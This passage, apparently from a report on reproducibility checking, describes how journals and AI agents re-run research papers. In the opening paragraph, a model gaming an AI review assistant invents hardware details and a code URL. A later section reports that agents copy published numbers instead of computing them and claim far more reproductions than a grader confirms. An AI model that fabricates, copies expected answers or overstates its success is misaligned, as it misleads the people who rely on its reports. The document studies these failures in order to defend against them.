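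Goldberg and colleagues then tested whether authors could fool the assistant. They had a second model rewrite the justifications without changing the papers. It made three attempts, received the assistant's feedback after each, and kept the version with the best score. The team scored the chosen versions again several times, so a single lucky score would not explain the result. The assessments improved on 14 of the 15 questions. Clearer wording may account for some of the improvement, but the second model also invented a description of the hardware and a web address for a code repository, and the assistant accepted both.

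Authors who were not trying to cheat also worked on the checklist more than on the paper. Of the 35 survey responses that described planned changes, 14 mentioned fuller justifications and 6 mentioned more detail on experiments, datasets or computing. When authors changed a justification before resubmitting, they at least doubled its length more than half the time.

The assistant read only text and never opened a link. Anyone who had tried the invented address would have found no code. So the experiment is strong evidence against judging authors' statements by reading them, but much weaker evidence against collecting them, since someone who is going to run the code can use the statements to find it.

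*Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (Dong, Zhang and Zheng, 2026) describes a checklist used in this way at the STAI-X conference, where an AI agent ran the code. Submitting authors filled in a row for each experimental table and figure in the main text. They gave the script, exact command, expected output and running time, and said whether the files could reproduce all, part or none of the result. They also gave a tolerance if they did not expect an exact match.

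For the job-training paper, the row for the main table would list the command and its expected output, 1,200. A checker who runs the command and gets 900 has found a specific contradiction to ask the authors about. Without the row, the checker would have to guess which script produced the table, and might get 900 only because they ran the wrong script. When Dong and colleagues repeated some of their audits with blank checklists, they found that the authors' answers had affected which code the agent examined and when it asked for a correction.

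This influence can also work in an author's favour. If she says that a result depends on private data or takes weeks to compute, the checker has a good reason not to check it. This will usually be true, but an author hiding a wrong number could say the same. Even then, a conference can quickly recompute the score from the model's stored outputs, as Hicsonmez and colleagues suggest. Five experienced reviewers who tried this took about 5 minutes with a short script and 45 minutes to an hour with a longer one.

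## What AI agents find when they re-run papers

Over 19 days in the summer of 2026, volunteers used AI agents to test claims from 2,226 machine learning papers, more than five times as many as the American Economic Association's lab handles in a year. An agent here is a language model that can run commands, read their output and choose the next step, so it can do much of what a student in that lab does. It can also make errors that a data editor seldom has to think about, such as copying the expected number from the paper.

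### The steps of an automated re-run

The system in *Scaling Reproducibility* (Xu and Yang 2026) follows roughly the same steps as the student. It starts from the PDF of a political science paper, finds the link to the replication package and downloads the files. It then adapts the code to a new machine, for instance by correcting folder paths, and runs all of it. While the code runs, the system records the coefficients and sample size of every regression.

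Next, it checks every coefficient in the paper's regression tables against that record. A coefficient matches if the computed number, rounded to as many decimals as the paper prints, equals the printed one. If the job-training code produced 1,200.38, that would match the printed 1,200. A paper counts as fully reproduced only if every coefficient in its main-text regression tables matches. If 80% or fewer match, the system looks for a fault and tries again, up to three times.

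Anthropic's model Claude directs the work, but fixed programs do all the calculations, so the same version of the system gives the same estimates every time it runs on the same files. Each stage saves its results, so anyone who doubts a verdict can trace it back to the regression behind it.

Getting the code ready is often harder than running it. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *PaperRepro*, point out that one script may need a file that another creates, even though the order for running them was never written down. Some scripts only show a figure on the screen, which leaves no saved output to compare with the paper. Their system edits copies of such scripts so that they save their output. A separate agent then does the comparison, so that the long record of the run doesn't interfere with it.

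Xu and Yang give the example of a 2017 study of vote buying in Colombia. Their system ran the study's 25 scripts and matched 31 of 35 coefficients. The other four depended on survey data with restricted access. The process took under four minutes, including some extra statistical tests.

This kind of matching leaves much unchecked. Xu and Yang ignore standard errors, because papers report them inconsistently and some depend on random numbers. A paper could therefore pass even if it wrongly called a result statistically significant. They also leave out figures, simulations and descriptive tables.

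### Tests on papers with known answers

When an agent fails to reproduce a paper's result, the agent or the paper may be at fault. To measure the agent alone, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, used results they had already reproduced by hand. They built 221 tasks from 54 papers and kept a result only if it came out the same in three manual runs. In ten of the tasks, essential data or code were missing, and the correct answer was to report that.

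Claude Code, a coding agent from Anthropic, got 93.4% of the tasks right, and OpenAI's Codex got 62.1%. A single wrong answer fails a whole paper, so the rates for papers were lower, at 78.0% and 35.8%. Codex gave no answer for 17.8% of tasks, often because it could not install a library or correct a folder path, while Claude Code always gave one. Both companies have since released stronger models.

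Nearly all the tasks used results that Alizadeh and colleagues knew would reproduce, so the 93.4% does not estimate how often social science results reproduce. The team also ran both agents on an older test with 28 social science papers. The agents got everything right when they could see the papers' titles and authors, but after the team removed those details, Claude Code's score fell to 88.9% and Codex's to 76.5%. The agents may have recalled or looked up some of the answers instead of doing the work.

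*RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) set a harder test with 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025. For each paper, the test specified one result to reproduce, a tolerance and a limit on computing time. Four agents each got one attempt at every paper. DeepSeek-V4-Flash performed best overall.

| What the authors had released | Papers | Reproduced by DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Code, data and the trained model's weights | 34 | 14 (41%) |
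| Code and data, but no weights | 33 | 9 (27%) |
| No code | 33 | 4 (12%) |

Without code, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 did slightly better, at 15%. The difference between 41% and 27% could be due to chance, but the difference between 41% and 12% probably isn't. Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of the cost, so the table is better evidence that releasing code helps than of what the best agents can do.

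More computing time would probably not have helped much, because failed runs used only 29% of their budget on average. The most common mistake, in 63 of the 400 runs, was writing a new version of the method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. Successful runs usually took a simpler approach, and at least 58 of the 73 used the authors' main script.

In another 76 runs, the agent followed the paper's method faithfully but got a result outside the tolerance. Nobody had reproduced these papers by hand on the same computers, so the cause could be the agent, random variation or a wrong number in the paper. The 59% failure rate in the table's top row therefore doesn't measure how often the NeurIPS papers themselves are at fault.

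### A survey of political science

Xu and Yang used their system to test how many published papers could be reproduced. They sampled eight papers a year from each of three leading political science journals between 2010 and 2025, 384 in all. Of these, 109 had no replication package and another 24 relied on restricted data. The system fully reproduced 237 of the remaining 251, or 94%. That includes ten papers whose code it first had to correct, which a data editor would probably have sent back. Counting those ten as failures lowers the rate to 90%.

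This rate is far higher than the 40% of R files that Trisovic and colleagues got to run to completion after simple automatic repairs. Their rate counts files and Xu and Yang's counts papers, so the two are not directly comparable. But much of the gap probably comes from the agent's ability to read an error message and fix its cause. Broken paths and missing libraries, which stopped many runs in the earlier mass executions, are now much less of an obstacle, but replication packages that were never posted remain one.

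The share of all papers that the system could fully reproduce rose from 29.6% before the journals adopted a joint transparency initiative, in 2015 or 2016, to 79.8% afterwards. Both figures are weighted by the number of papers each journal published. Xu and Yang credit the journals' checks before publication more than the rules on posting files, but their evidence for this is thin. The *American Journal of Political Science* began outside checks in 2015 and reached 84.4%, while the *Journal of Politics* began its own only around 2021 and reached 81.2%. Rules that made authors post their files could explain most of the rise.

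### Three conferences in 2026

The summer's large volunteer effort covered papers from ICML. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, organised it with the research site AlphaXiv. Participants chose a paper and had a coding agent try to reproduce its claims. Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026*, a guide written for the agents, told them to test their code on a small scale, run a substantial experiment where feasible, and record the exact command and output for each claim in a public logbook. If a paper's code had not been released, the agent had to write its own. An automated judge then gave each claim a verdict.

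In August, Abid reported the results for Hugging Face in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*. The 1,221 participants produced 6,816 logbooks covering 35,908 claims. The judge verified at least one claim in 51% of the papers, and 266 papers (12%) reproduced in full. In 23% of the papers, at least one claim was false or in dispute. Many of the other cases were inconclusive because materials were missing or the test was too small.

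Both percentages depend on how many claims people tested per paper, since one verdict is enough to put a paper in either group, and a paper can be in both. The average is about 16 claims. If an agent and the judge together wrongly called a true claim false only 1% of the time, a paper with 16 true claims would have about a 15% chance (1 − 0.99^16) of at least one false alarm. A figure of 23% could therefore include many sound papers unless somebody reviews the alarms.

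The verdicts also cover very different kinds of test. Hugging Face let participants replace a paper's language model with a similar open one, provided the model was not the subject of the research, and still counted the result as a full reproduction, although this is closer to a robustness check. One participant, JIghomena, in *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge*, had a small Claude model answer ten mathematics problems as a stand-in for the experiments in a paper about running language models on long texts. The logbook lists an estimated score of two points for "toy-scale" results, compared with four for two full reproductions.

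Full falsifications earned the same two points as full reproductions. This avoids rewarding agents only for confirming a paper's claims, but it also encourages them to look for easy contradictions. In a *Falsification logbook* on a test of relational reasoning, another participant marked all six of a paper's claims as false after a few seconds of arithmetic on the paper's own figures, without running any model. The paper claimed that performance dropped by 45% in one case, but the participant calculated 35%. If that is right, the paper needs a correction, but performance still dropped.

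STAI-X, a much smaller conference, audited its 36 accepted papers before publishing them. Dong and colleagues gave the agent up to 30 minutes for each of the 133 tables and figures. The agent produced fresh output for 48 of them, sometimes from a reduced version of the experiment, and none for the other 85.

| Outcome of the agent's run | Results | Authors had to act | No action needed |
|---|---|---|---|
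| Produced output | 48 | 3 | 45 |
| Produced no output | 85 | 17 | 68 |

A failed run was therefore weak evidence that the authors had done something wrong. In about half of all the results, lack of time or computing power limited the check, and in other cases the authors had already disclosed what was missing. The three successful runs that led to requests produced incomplete output or numbers that differed from the paper's. Of the 20 issues, 14 involved missing code, and nine of those came from one paper.

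MLSys, a conference on machine learning systems, also used an agent in 2026. Dong and colleagues, citing a report by Juncheng Yang, write that authors fixed or explained the problems the agent found, and the agent then checked their responses. For some papers, the agent relied on the authors' training logs instead of repeating the training.

### Results that pass when they should fail

An agent that can read the paper can read the number it is supposed to compute. Alizadeh and colleagues measured how often agents did this on the ten tasks that missing data or code made impossible. They gave the agents only the package, then the package and the paper, and then both with an instruction to explore defensible alternatives and choose the results closest to the published ones.

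| What the agent received | Claude Code correctly reported that it could not reproduce the result | Codex did so |
|---|---|---|
| Package only | 100% | 100% |
| Package and paper | 63.3% | 90% |
| Package, paper and instruction to match it | 70% | 60% |

In the other cases, the agents tended to give the number printed in the paper. Alizadeh and colleagues blame the instruction for Claude Code's drop from 100% to 70%, but Claude Code did no better when given the paper and a neutral prompt. The wording seems to have affected only Codex. Each percentage is based on 30 answers, so small differences mean little.

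Withholding the paper from the agent that runs the code would reduce accuracy only slightly. Across all 221 tasks, seeing the paper raised Claude Code's score only from 93.4% to 94.5%, and Codex's from 62.1% to 65.4%. A separate program could then compare the output with the published tables. Someone would still have to read the paper and the code together to check whether they describe the same method.

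Even when the paper is hidden, an agent can copy the results if the package contains them. Authors often save their results in a file, and a script that reads this file will print a table matching the paper's without repeating the experiment. *Artisan* (Baek and Pradel, 2026) presents an agent that helps with artifact evaluation. According to Dong and colleagues, it checks whether a result was calculated or copied from the stored files.

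Authors' instructions can lead an agent to the saved results. The checklist for one STAI-X paper told the agent to assemble a table from saved results, and in three repeat audits with that checklist, the agent did only that. The table's numbers also reproduced when the checklist was blank, but in one of those audits the agent checked the code that had generated the data and found that its threshold differed from the one in the paper.

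Agents' own reports of success are also unreliable. In the test by Salunkhe and colleagues, agents claimed 128 reproductions, but the grader confirmed only 73. MiniMax-M2.7 claimed 43, and the grader confirmed 10 of its runs. DeepSeek-V4-Flash claimed only 19, while the grader confirmed 27, so reducing every agent's claims by the same percentage would not correct them.

The grader was another language model, Claude Sonnet 5. It worked from the logs and output files, treated each agent's report as unproven, and sometimes recalculated a score from the saved outputs. A number copied from the paper earned zero. Three people also graded the runs without seeing the model's scores, and their list of successful runs matched the model's with an F1 score of 0.82, where 1 means identical lists. If the people had also confirmed 73 runs, about 60 runs would be on both lists and 13 on each list alone.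 An automated grader is therefore much more reliable than the agent's own report, but it still gets a fair number of individual cases wrong, or at least disagrees with people about them.

### False alarms

Wrongly claiming that a paper's result is wrong can damage an author's reputation. Dong and colleagues report that the ICML organisers withdrew one such claim after finding that the reproduction had compared runtimes in different units. For example, 2 seconds is 2,000 milliseconds, so a program that ignores the units will find a difference of a factor of 1,000. A person who knew roughly how long such code takes to run would probably have noticed the mistake.

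At ICML, independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers. Some teams may have tested different versions of a claim, but where two teams ran the same test and disagreed, at least one result must be wrong. This is a reason to let several people attempt the same paper, as Hugging Face did, because a single logbook would not have revealed the disagreement.

Agents can also measure the wrong released file, which Salunkhe and colleagues found in 38 of the 400 runs. Stronger agents did this about as often as weaker ones. For seven papers, the released model's description or settings file gave a different setting from the paper, so an agent that follows the file may miss the published number even if the original experiment was sound.

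Repeating an audit can change its outcome. Dong and colleagues ran the same audit three times on the ten STAI-X papers that had issues, and the agent flagged 22, 25 and 21 of their 39 results as needing action from the authors. In *Agent-Based Software Artifact Evaluation*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that detailed guidance brought their agent's judgements closer to those of human reviewers, but its conclusions still varied between runs. Human reviewers can disagree too. At *Management Science*, two reviewers of the same package did so 14% of the time.

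### Author replies and human review

STAI-X gave authors a chance to answer before anyone decided that their paper had a problem. One agent checked each result, and another examined the evidence and the authors' checklist to decide whether a request to the authors was justified. A human reviewer had to approve the request before the authors saw it. Each approved request appeared in a private online folder for the paper, along with the commands the agent had run and their output.

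Dong and colleagues illustrate the exchange with an invented paper that reports errors of 0.80 and 0.60 for two models. The agent runs the code and gets 0.64 and 0.36. The author replies that the script printed the mean squared error, while the paper reports its square root, and then corrects the script. The agent reruns it, gets 0.80 and 0.60, and recommends closing the issue, but the reviewer makes the final decision. Without the reply, a checker might have concluded that both published numbers were wrong.

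In the real audit, all ten teams with issues updated their code. Four added data, and two revised their papers. The conference would not include a paper in its proceedings while an issue was open, so the teams had the same reason to cooperate as economists whose papers have been conditionally accepted.

The agent recommended closing 15 of the 20 issues after the authors replied. Reviewers closed two more without asking the authors for anything else. In one, the agent had reported code as missing when it was elsewhere in the package. In the other, a reviewer accepted a figure redrawn from the authors' saved timings. The last three needed further explanations from the authors.

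Some issues were closed without a full reproduction. In six of the 15 cases, the agent confirmed that the authors had supplied the missing code but lacked the time or data to fully reproduce the result. The process was good at getting authors to complete their packages, but less informative about whether all the numbers were right.

The ICML organisers re-examined every claimed falsification, according to Salunkhe and colleagues. Abid reports that some were mistaken, but that authors confirmed several others and began corrections. The confirmed problems included a flawed theorem, a formula that differed between a paper and its code, and a score distorted by filler tokens, which programs add to make texts the same length. Agents that only compared final numbers would probably have missed the first two. Reviewing only claimed falsifications does not catch claims that agents wrongly verified.

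*AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) compared teams of researchers who assessed papers with and without general-purpose language models. The models gave the teams no measurable advantage, and teams that used them detected fewer major errors. Perhaps people look less closely once a model has produced a plausible answer. Models working autonomously had a reproduction rate of 37%, which Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues consider useful where nobody would otherwise check the papers.

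The human judgements that researchers use to score agents can be wrong too. *REPRO-Bench* (2025) tested whether agents could match published human assessments of 112 social science papers, and the best agent matched 36.6% of them. Zhang and colleagues later corrected a few errors in the benchmark's answers.

### What the checks cost

Salunkhe and colleagues paid an average of $12.21 per run, mostly for computing time. Only 73 runs succeeded, so the average cost per confirmed reproduction was $66. The American Economic Association spends far more, $930 to $1,000 per article, but its lab checks whole papers, while each agent run attempted only one result and most runs failed.

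The costs of the conference audits are harder to add up. Hugging Face offered $20 of computing credit to each of the first 750 participants, a total of at most $15,000, and many participants presumably also paid for their own agents. At STAI-X, a repeat audit took a median of 40 minutes per paper and processed about 25 million tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. Dong and colleagues do not report what this cost or how many hours authors and reviewers spent correcting the agent.

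## How checkers choose what to re-run

Even when an agent can try to reproduce a result for about twelve dollars, somebody has to decide which papers to check, and which results within them. That decision affects what a success rate means. A 90% success rate could describe everything a journal published last year, or only the papers that a few volunteers found interesting.

| Selection rule | Example | Who or what picks the papers | What the outcome supports |
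|---|---|---|---|
| Every paper in scope | American Economic Association | The journals' policy | Corrections to those papers, but no rate for the field |
| A lighter check for one kind of paper | *Papers and Proceedings* | The type of publication | A statement that the package looks complete |
| Stratified random sample | SCORE | Chance, within each journal and year | An estimated rate, as far as checkers can test the sample |
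| Shortlist | Institute for Replication | The organisers, then the teams | Findings about those papers, and a rough rate for similar ones |
| Free choice | Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge | Volunteers | Findings about those papers only |

### Every paper, with exceptions

At the American Economic Association, any article that analyses data or runs simulations is subject to checks, according to the AEA Data Editor's *impacts of aea data editing*, so nobody has to judge which papers look important or suspicious. Authors know from the start that someone will probably try to run their code, which gives them a reason to keep it in order. *Management Science* also reviewed every package, and some authors told the editor that they had changed their habits for this reason. If a journal checked only one paper in twenty, its authors would have much less reason to keep their code in order.

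The American Economic Association (AEA) promises to run code only "within reasonable limits of time and computing resources". If the lab lacks the data, software or computing power to run the code, it either asks an outside expert to run it or only reads it, according to the AEA Data Editor's *Guidance on testing replicability of code*. So the papers that nobody re-runs are mostly those with restricted data or very heavy computation, and they may differ from the rest.

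The lab's records also can't provide a failure rate for economics as a whole, because they cover only one publisher's journals, and authors who know about the check can prepare for it and revise until they pass.

The American Economic Association decides by type of publication, and for *Papers and Proceedings* a student only confirms that the package is complete. The form for the 2025 volume, *Papers and Proceedings Deposit Evaluation*, calls even for the code behind every number quoted in a sentence. The data team at *Economic Inquiry* also checks archives for completeness. Under a fixed rule, an author can't get the lighter check by arguing that her paper is low-risk. But two packages under the same policy may have had very different checks, so a reader has to know which kind of article gets which.

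### A random sample that shrinks

SCORE's organisers wanted to estimate a rate, so they chose papers at random. Miske and colleagues describe aiming for five eligible papers a year from each of 62 journals over ten years. If a paper had no suitable claim, they drew another from the same journal and year. This produced 3,000 papers, and a second stratified draw reduced them to 600.

The team could look for data for all 600 randomly sampled papers, so the sample gives a sound estimate of how often authors' data were available. The papers that analysts re-ran were not a random sample, because analysts could test only papers with data and chose among those according to the methods, software and topics they knew. Political science made up 14% of the 600 papers but 29% of those with a completed reproduction. The share from business research fell from 20% to under 10%.

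Correcting for the mix of fields lowers the reproduction rates moderately. The accepted manuscript gives separate rates for political science, economics and the other four fields combined. Weighting these by each group's share of the 600 papers lowers the rate of at least approximate reproduction from 72% to 69%, and the rate of precise reproduction from 53% to 47%. This weighting cannot correct for differences within a field, such as more careful authors being more willing to share their data.

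### A shortlist and a survey of reasons

Of the 110 reports from the Institute for Replication, 27 came from researchers whom its board had recommended, and 83 came from "replication games", one-day events for teams of about three to five people. About three weeks before each event, the Institute offered every team a shortlist of papers in its subfield, five on average.

This procedure over-represents studies with public data and under-represents some topics. The supplement to *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* compares the economics papers with a random sample from the field's top 100 journals and finds too few papers on financial economics, international economics and quantitative methods.

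The teams could also have biased the results by choosing papers they distrusted, which would have made the literature look worse than it is. The Institute therefore asked each team why it had chosen its paper and let it give more than one reason.

| Reason for choosing the paper | Share of teams |
|---|---|
| Methods used | about 45% |
| Journal of publication | 36% |
| Time needed to reproduce the results | about 25% |
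| Size of the replication package | about 19% |
| Belief that the main results would not hold up | 3.6% |

Another 13.6% of teams had no choice, because they were working on an assigned paper.

Suspicion can't have affected the reproduction rate much, because only four of the 110 teams (3.6%) cited it. Even if all four of their papers had failed, excluding them would raise the rate only from 85% to about 88%. However, the teams gave their reasons after finishing their reports, and may have misremembered them or not wanted to admit they had been looking for a weak paper.

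Running time and package size are a bigger concern. A team that prefers short running times and small packages will tend to get simpler code, which was easier to reproduce in the finance experiment. This would raise the success rate, which fits the Institute's warning about its sample.

### Experienced checkers find more problems

The outcome also depends on who does the checking. About half of the Institute's checkers were graduate students. The Institute gave its database to six teams of analysts to test whether published results survived robustness checks less often when the checkers had more coding experience. Each team chose its own measure of experience and its own statistical method.

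More experienced checkers tended to find lower robustness. With each analyst team weighted equally, 86% of the estimates of this relationship were negative, and 43% were both negative and statistically significant. None of the positive estimates was significant. Experience in academia showed a similar but weaker pattern. *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* attributes this to experienced checkers being better at spotting problems, and concludes that the 72% robustness rate would probably have been lower if every paper had had equally skilled checkers.

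The difference is unlikely to come from experienced teams deliberately picking weaker papers, since the teams that chose a paper because they doubted it tended to be less experienced. It is harder to rule out that experienced teams ran more demanding checks, because all teams were free to decide what to change. The difference would then come partly from the tests and not only from skill at spotting errors.

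The finding concerns robustness checks, which take judgement. Experience may matter less for a plain re-run, where the checker mostly compares two numbers. But if the task includes looking for mistakes in the code, a beginner's report of no problems is weaker evidence than an expert's.

### Free choice

NeurIPS let volunteers in the 2026 Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge pick any recent paper or set of papers from a leading machine learning conference or journal. Only finished and accepted studies counted, which added a second stage of selection. Researchers could nominate their own accepted papers, or an editor of the journal could do so. Someone who gave up because of broken code had nothing to submit. Leaving out abandoned attempts can raise a success rate a great deal, as it did on the public website for economics papers.

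A volunteer's report can still be excellent evidence about the paper it covers. But combining such reports doesn't give a reproducibility rate for the field, because nobody knows how volunteers' choices of papers relate to the papers' quality. Letting volunteers choose also doesn't put much pressure on authors. In 2019, participants claimed only a small share of the papers accepted at NeurIPS, so an author with an obscure or expensive experiment could expect that nobody would re-run it.

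### Which results within a paper

Some economics journals check every result. The Economic Journal's *Frequently Asked Questions* and the Econometric Society's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* both require the package to produce all tables, figures and in-text numbers, including those in online appendices. Advanced PhD students run the code, and authors usually hear back within about two weeks.

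SCORE, by contrast, took a single key claim from most papers. A trained coder traced the claim from the paper's abstract to the statistical result behind it. If the abstract of the job-training paper stated that the course raises earnings, the coder would trace that claim to the coefficient of 1,200 dollars in the main table. An analyst would then check that coefficient but would miss an error in an appendix table.

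Tracing the claim to the abstract prevents the analyst from picking whichever number is easiest to reproduce, but it is slow. Coders extracted 7,066 claims by hand, according to the Center for Open Science's *next steps for the score project*. The total is well above 3,000 because they took all the main claims from some papers.

For 200 of the 600 papers in the reproduction study, the coders extracted every main claim, including those that rested on non-significant results. The team favored papers whose materials were likely to be available, rather than choosing at random, and made some adjustment to balance the fields. Analysts tested between 1 and 37 claims per paper and judged their reproductions successful for 62% of papers but 81% of claims. Counting by claim gives more weight to papers in which analysts tested many, so the success rate was 19 percentage points higher by claim than by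 paper.

The number of results checked also affects a paper's chance of passing. If each result has a 95% chance of reproducing, independently of the others, a check of one result will pass 95% of papers, while a check of ten results that all have to match will pass about 60% (0.95^10). Real errors probably cluster in the same papers, which would narrow the gap, but pass rates from checks of a single claim are still not comparable with those from checks of every table.

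The Institute for Replication let its teams choose which claims to investigate, so its reproducibility scores cover only those claims. According to the supplement, teams may have preferred central or statistically significant ones. FORRT's *Execution of Reproductions*, a guide from a network that promotes training in open research, cites advice to test results that are essential to a paper's main argument. Under the guide, checkers may also test secondary results that matter in some other context, but they must justify either choice in the report.

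### Results that take weeks to compute

Running time can determine which results a checker re-runs, before the checker considers their importance. The American Economic Association asks authors to give a separate running time for each part of the replication package if the times differ a lot, so a checker can see which results are practical to re-run.

One solution is to separate the slow part of a reproduction from the fast part. The AEA Data Editor's *Some remarks on challenges and solutions when conducting reproducibility checking* (2023) describes an article whose data processing took about three weeks and whose core analysis took a few minutes. The authors put the analysis in a self-contained package on Code Ocean, a service that runs code online, so a reader could repeat it with a couple of clicks. The whole pipeline remained in the main replication package. A reader who runs only the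 quick part confirms that the processed data give the published results, but does not check the processing that produced those data.

The *Economic Journal* and the Econometric Society ask authors for a reduced version of their code when the full version would take too long to run. The reduced version might repeat a simulation fewer times, or solve an economic model for one given set of parameters instead of searching for the best-fitting set. The journal publishes it alongside the original code.

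Suppose the job-training researchers estimated the standard error of their coefficient at $400 by redrawing their sample of workers 10,000 times and re-estimating the equation each time. To save time, a checker might use only 100 redraws. The relative error of a standard deviation estimated from B draws is roughly 1/√(2B), or about 7% for 100 draws, so the shorter run could easily give $370 or $430. That is enough to show that the code works and that $400 is about right, but the checker can't require the results to match to the last decimal.

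A conference that uses agents can instead set a time limit, as STAI-X did for each table and figure. The limit is the same for every paper, but in practice it exempts experiments that take too long to run.

### If the developer or the budget chooses

None of the five selection rules lets authors choose which results to check. SCORE came closest, because authors could in effect withdraw their paper by not sharing the data, so the papers checked were no longer a random sample. An AI developer that invites outsiders to check its evaluation report might have much more control, because it could decide which tests they re-run.

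Suppose a report contains 50 scores, of which 12 are wrong. If outsiders pick ten scores at random to check, they have less than a 5% chance of missing all 12. Ten matches would therefore be fairly good evidence that under a quarter of the scores are wrong. But if the developer picks the ten, all of them could match even if the other 40 were wrong. Even an honest developer may offer the tests it has documented best, which are also the most likely to reproduce.

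A small budget can also lead checkers to favor tests that are cheaper to re-run. A test made up of short multiple-choice questions may take minutes. One in which the model works as an agent for hours costs far more, and its score depends on more of the harness. In the finance experiment, complex code failed more often, and Raff never managed to reproduce a machine learning paper that needed a computing cluster. If AI evaluations follow the same pattern, the success rate for cheap tests will overstate the rate for expensive ones.

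Outsiders could instead re-run a random part of an expensive test, much as journals accept a reduced simulation. If they re-ran 50 of the 500 programming tasks behind the 78% score, chosen at random and attempted once each, the result would have a standard deviation of √(0.78 × 0.22/50), or about 6 percentage points. They would probably notice if the true score were 55%, but not if it were 74%.

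## Checking results when data cannot be shared

Choosing results at random works only if the checkers can re-run them, and restricted data, such as tax records or a company's sales, often prevent this. Vilhuber (2026), in *TRACE*, reports that 62% of the 384 papers his lab assessed in 2025 used data with some access restrictions. The lab got private access to the data for 45% of those. For the other 131 or so, about a third of all papers, it had to find someone else to run the code or do without a re-run. Fišar and colleagues had the same problem with 29% of papers at *Management Science*.

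Restricted data are the closest thing journals have to an unreleased AI model or a secret set of test questions. Developers keep a model's weights private because the weights are their main product. Test writers keep their questions secret because a model that has seen them in training will score too high. These reasons are as legitimate as a pension fund's reasons for restricting its data, but readers still cannot check the numbers. Journals and researchers have developed several arrangements for such cases, listed here roughly from weakest to strongest.

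| Arrangement | Who runs the code | What a reader can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Exemption with documentation | Only the authors | Where the data are and how to apply for them |
| Inspection of the code | Only the authors | Also whether the code looks complete |
| Third-party verification | Someone who already has access | Whether the numbers come out again |
| Certification in a secure data centre | An agency's accredited staff | The same, from a specialist with no part in the research |
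| Signed execution | The authors, on hardware that records the run | Whether this code produced this output |

### What exempt authors still owe

The American Economic Association's current policy exempts authors from supplying restricted data, but not from its other requirements. They must still publish all their code, name the source of the data with contact details, keep the data and code for at least five years, and give reasonable help to anyone trying to reproduce the work. In rare cases the editors can relax one of these conditions, but the article's acknowledgements must say so, and the authors must still tell the data editor where the data came from.

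The American Economic Association's *AEA Data and Code Policies and Guidance* requires that access to the data be "nonexclusive to the authors". Vilhuber (2023), in *Reproducibility and Transparency versus Privacy and Confidentiality*, explains this requirement by comparing authors to firms that behave better when a competitor could enter their market. An author who knows that somebody else could get the same data has a reason to be careful. Vilhuber hypothesizes that one independent outsider might be enough.

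By this reasoning, the number of people who can get the data matters more than whether the data are confidential. In October 2021, 1,042 researchers were working on projects with confidential US Census Bureau data, whereas only a handful have ever used eBay's transaction records. Access can also end. The property company Zillow gave academics free data on house sales for years, then stopped taking applications in July 2021. A check close to publication may therefore be the only one possible.

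An AI developer with this kind of exemption would publish its harness, settings and grader, keep the tested version of the model for some years, and explain how outsiders could apply to use it. If nobody outside the company could ever get access, the report would fail the Association's test.

### Reading the code of the German pension paper

One paper that the Association's lab could only read is *Reference Points for Retirement Behavior* (Seibold, 2021), the study of German retirement discussed earlier. Seibold used administrative records on all German retirees, which he had no right to post, to study 644 points at which the pension rules abruptly change a person's benefits. He found that money alone could not explain why so many people retire at the official ages.

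In his talk *Data and Replication Policies in Economics*, Seibold (2023) describes spending a week at the German State Pension Fund rerunning all his code for the replication package. He found one small error in his results and told the editor. The data editor contacted the data providers, but because the data were confidential, the lab did only what Seibold calls a "manual" check. It matched each of his programs with the results and datasets, and asked him to add some missing items.

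A check like this can find a table that no program produces, or a dataset that the README leaves out. A careful reader might also notice that a regression omits a variable. But nobody at the lab could tell whether the programs gave the published numbers. Seibold found the error himself, because preparing the package made him run everything again. The policy improved the paper even without an outside re-run, although this depended on his honesty.

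Some journals, though not the Association's, also require an artificial dataset for testing the code. For an AI evaluation, the equivalent would be for an outsider to read the harness and grader and run them on a small public model. This could reveal a grader that passes wrong answers, but could not confirm that the secret model scored 78%.

### Third-party verification

Before looking for a third party, the lab tries to get access to the data. The AEA Data Editor's *NDAs, DUAs in the verification process* (2023) describes several ways to do this. If a contract lets authors add a research assistant, they can often add the journal's checker on the same terms. Some data owners let authors send a private copy, which the AEA Data Editor deletes after the check. The lab can sometimes apply for the data directly. It can also sometimes log in to a computer that already holds the data, as it has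 at Harvard Business School and Uppsala University.

These efforts often succeed. In the year to November 2023, authors said 112 times that they might be able to provide private access, and the lab pursued 86 of those offers. It also approached data owners directly in 22 cases, some for the same papers. It got access in 84 cases. Other attempts fail for reasons that have little to do with the research. Vilhuber had permission to use Swedish prison records on a remote server, but only while he was in Europe, and his trip was cancelled because of the pandemic.

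If the lab cannot access the data, it can ask someone who already has lawful access to run the code. This is called third-party verification. It happens only about a dozen times a year, and not always because the data are confidential.

The American Economic Association's *Policy and Protocol on Third-Party Verifications* requires that a third-party checker have access to the data, not work for the Association's editorial offices, and have had no part in the project. The checker also discloses any conflicts of interest and promises to work at arm's length from the author, but the protocol does not require them to sign anything. They may well have signed an agreement with the data's owner, but that agreement is meant to protect the data and does not ensure that the check is independent.

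The checker's independence comes mainly from sending everything through the data editor. The lab first verifies that the package is complete apart from the data. The checker then downloads the package from a location the data editor provides, and may not take code or instructions from the author. They follow only the README, and consider whether a stranger could use it to find and obtain the data. They may contact the author only to get access to the data. Their report goes to the data editor and must mention any help they received. The template letter in the AEA Data Editor's *Protocol for Third-party Verifications* asks for the report within ten days.

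This stops an author from quietly sending the checker a corrected file, but the two are still likely to know each other when only a few dozen people use a dataset. For a paper on prisons in Mississippi, a graduate student who had access through the author ran the code. Vilhuber concedes that this was not quite arm's length, although the check led to some minor corrections.

Other checks had fewer complications. The code for a 2021 paper by Chris Conlon and Eric So on common ownership of companies used a connection to a financial database, and Cornell's subscription did not include that connection. A third party who had it found the package "perfectly reproducible", according to the AEA Data Editor. For another paper, an employee of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics ran the code on the restricted part of one of the bureau's surveys.

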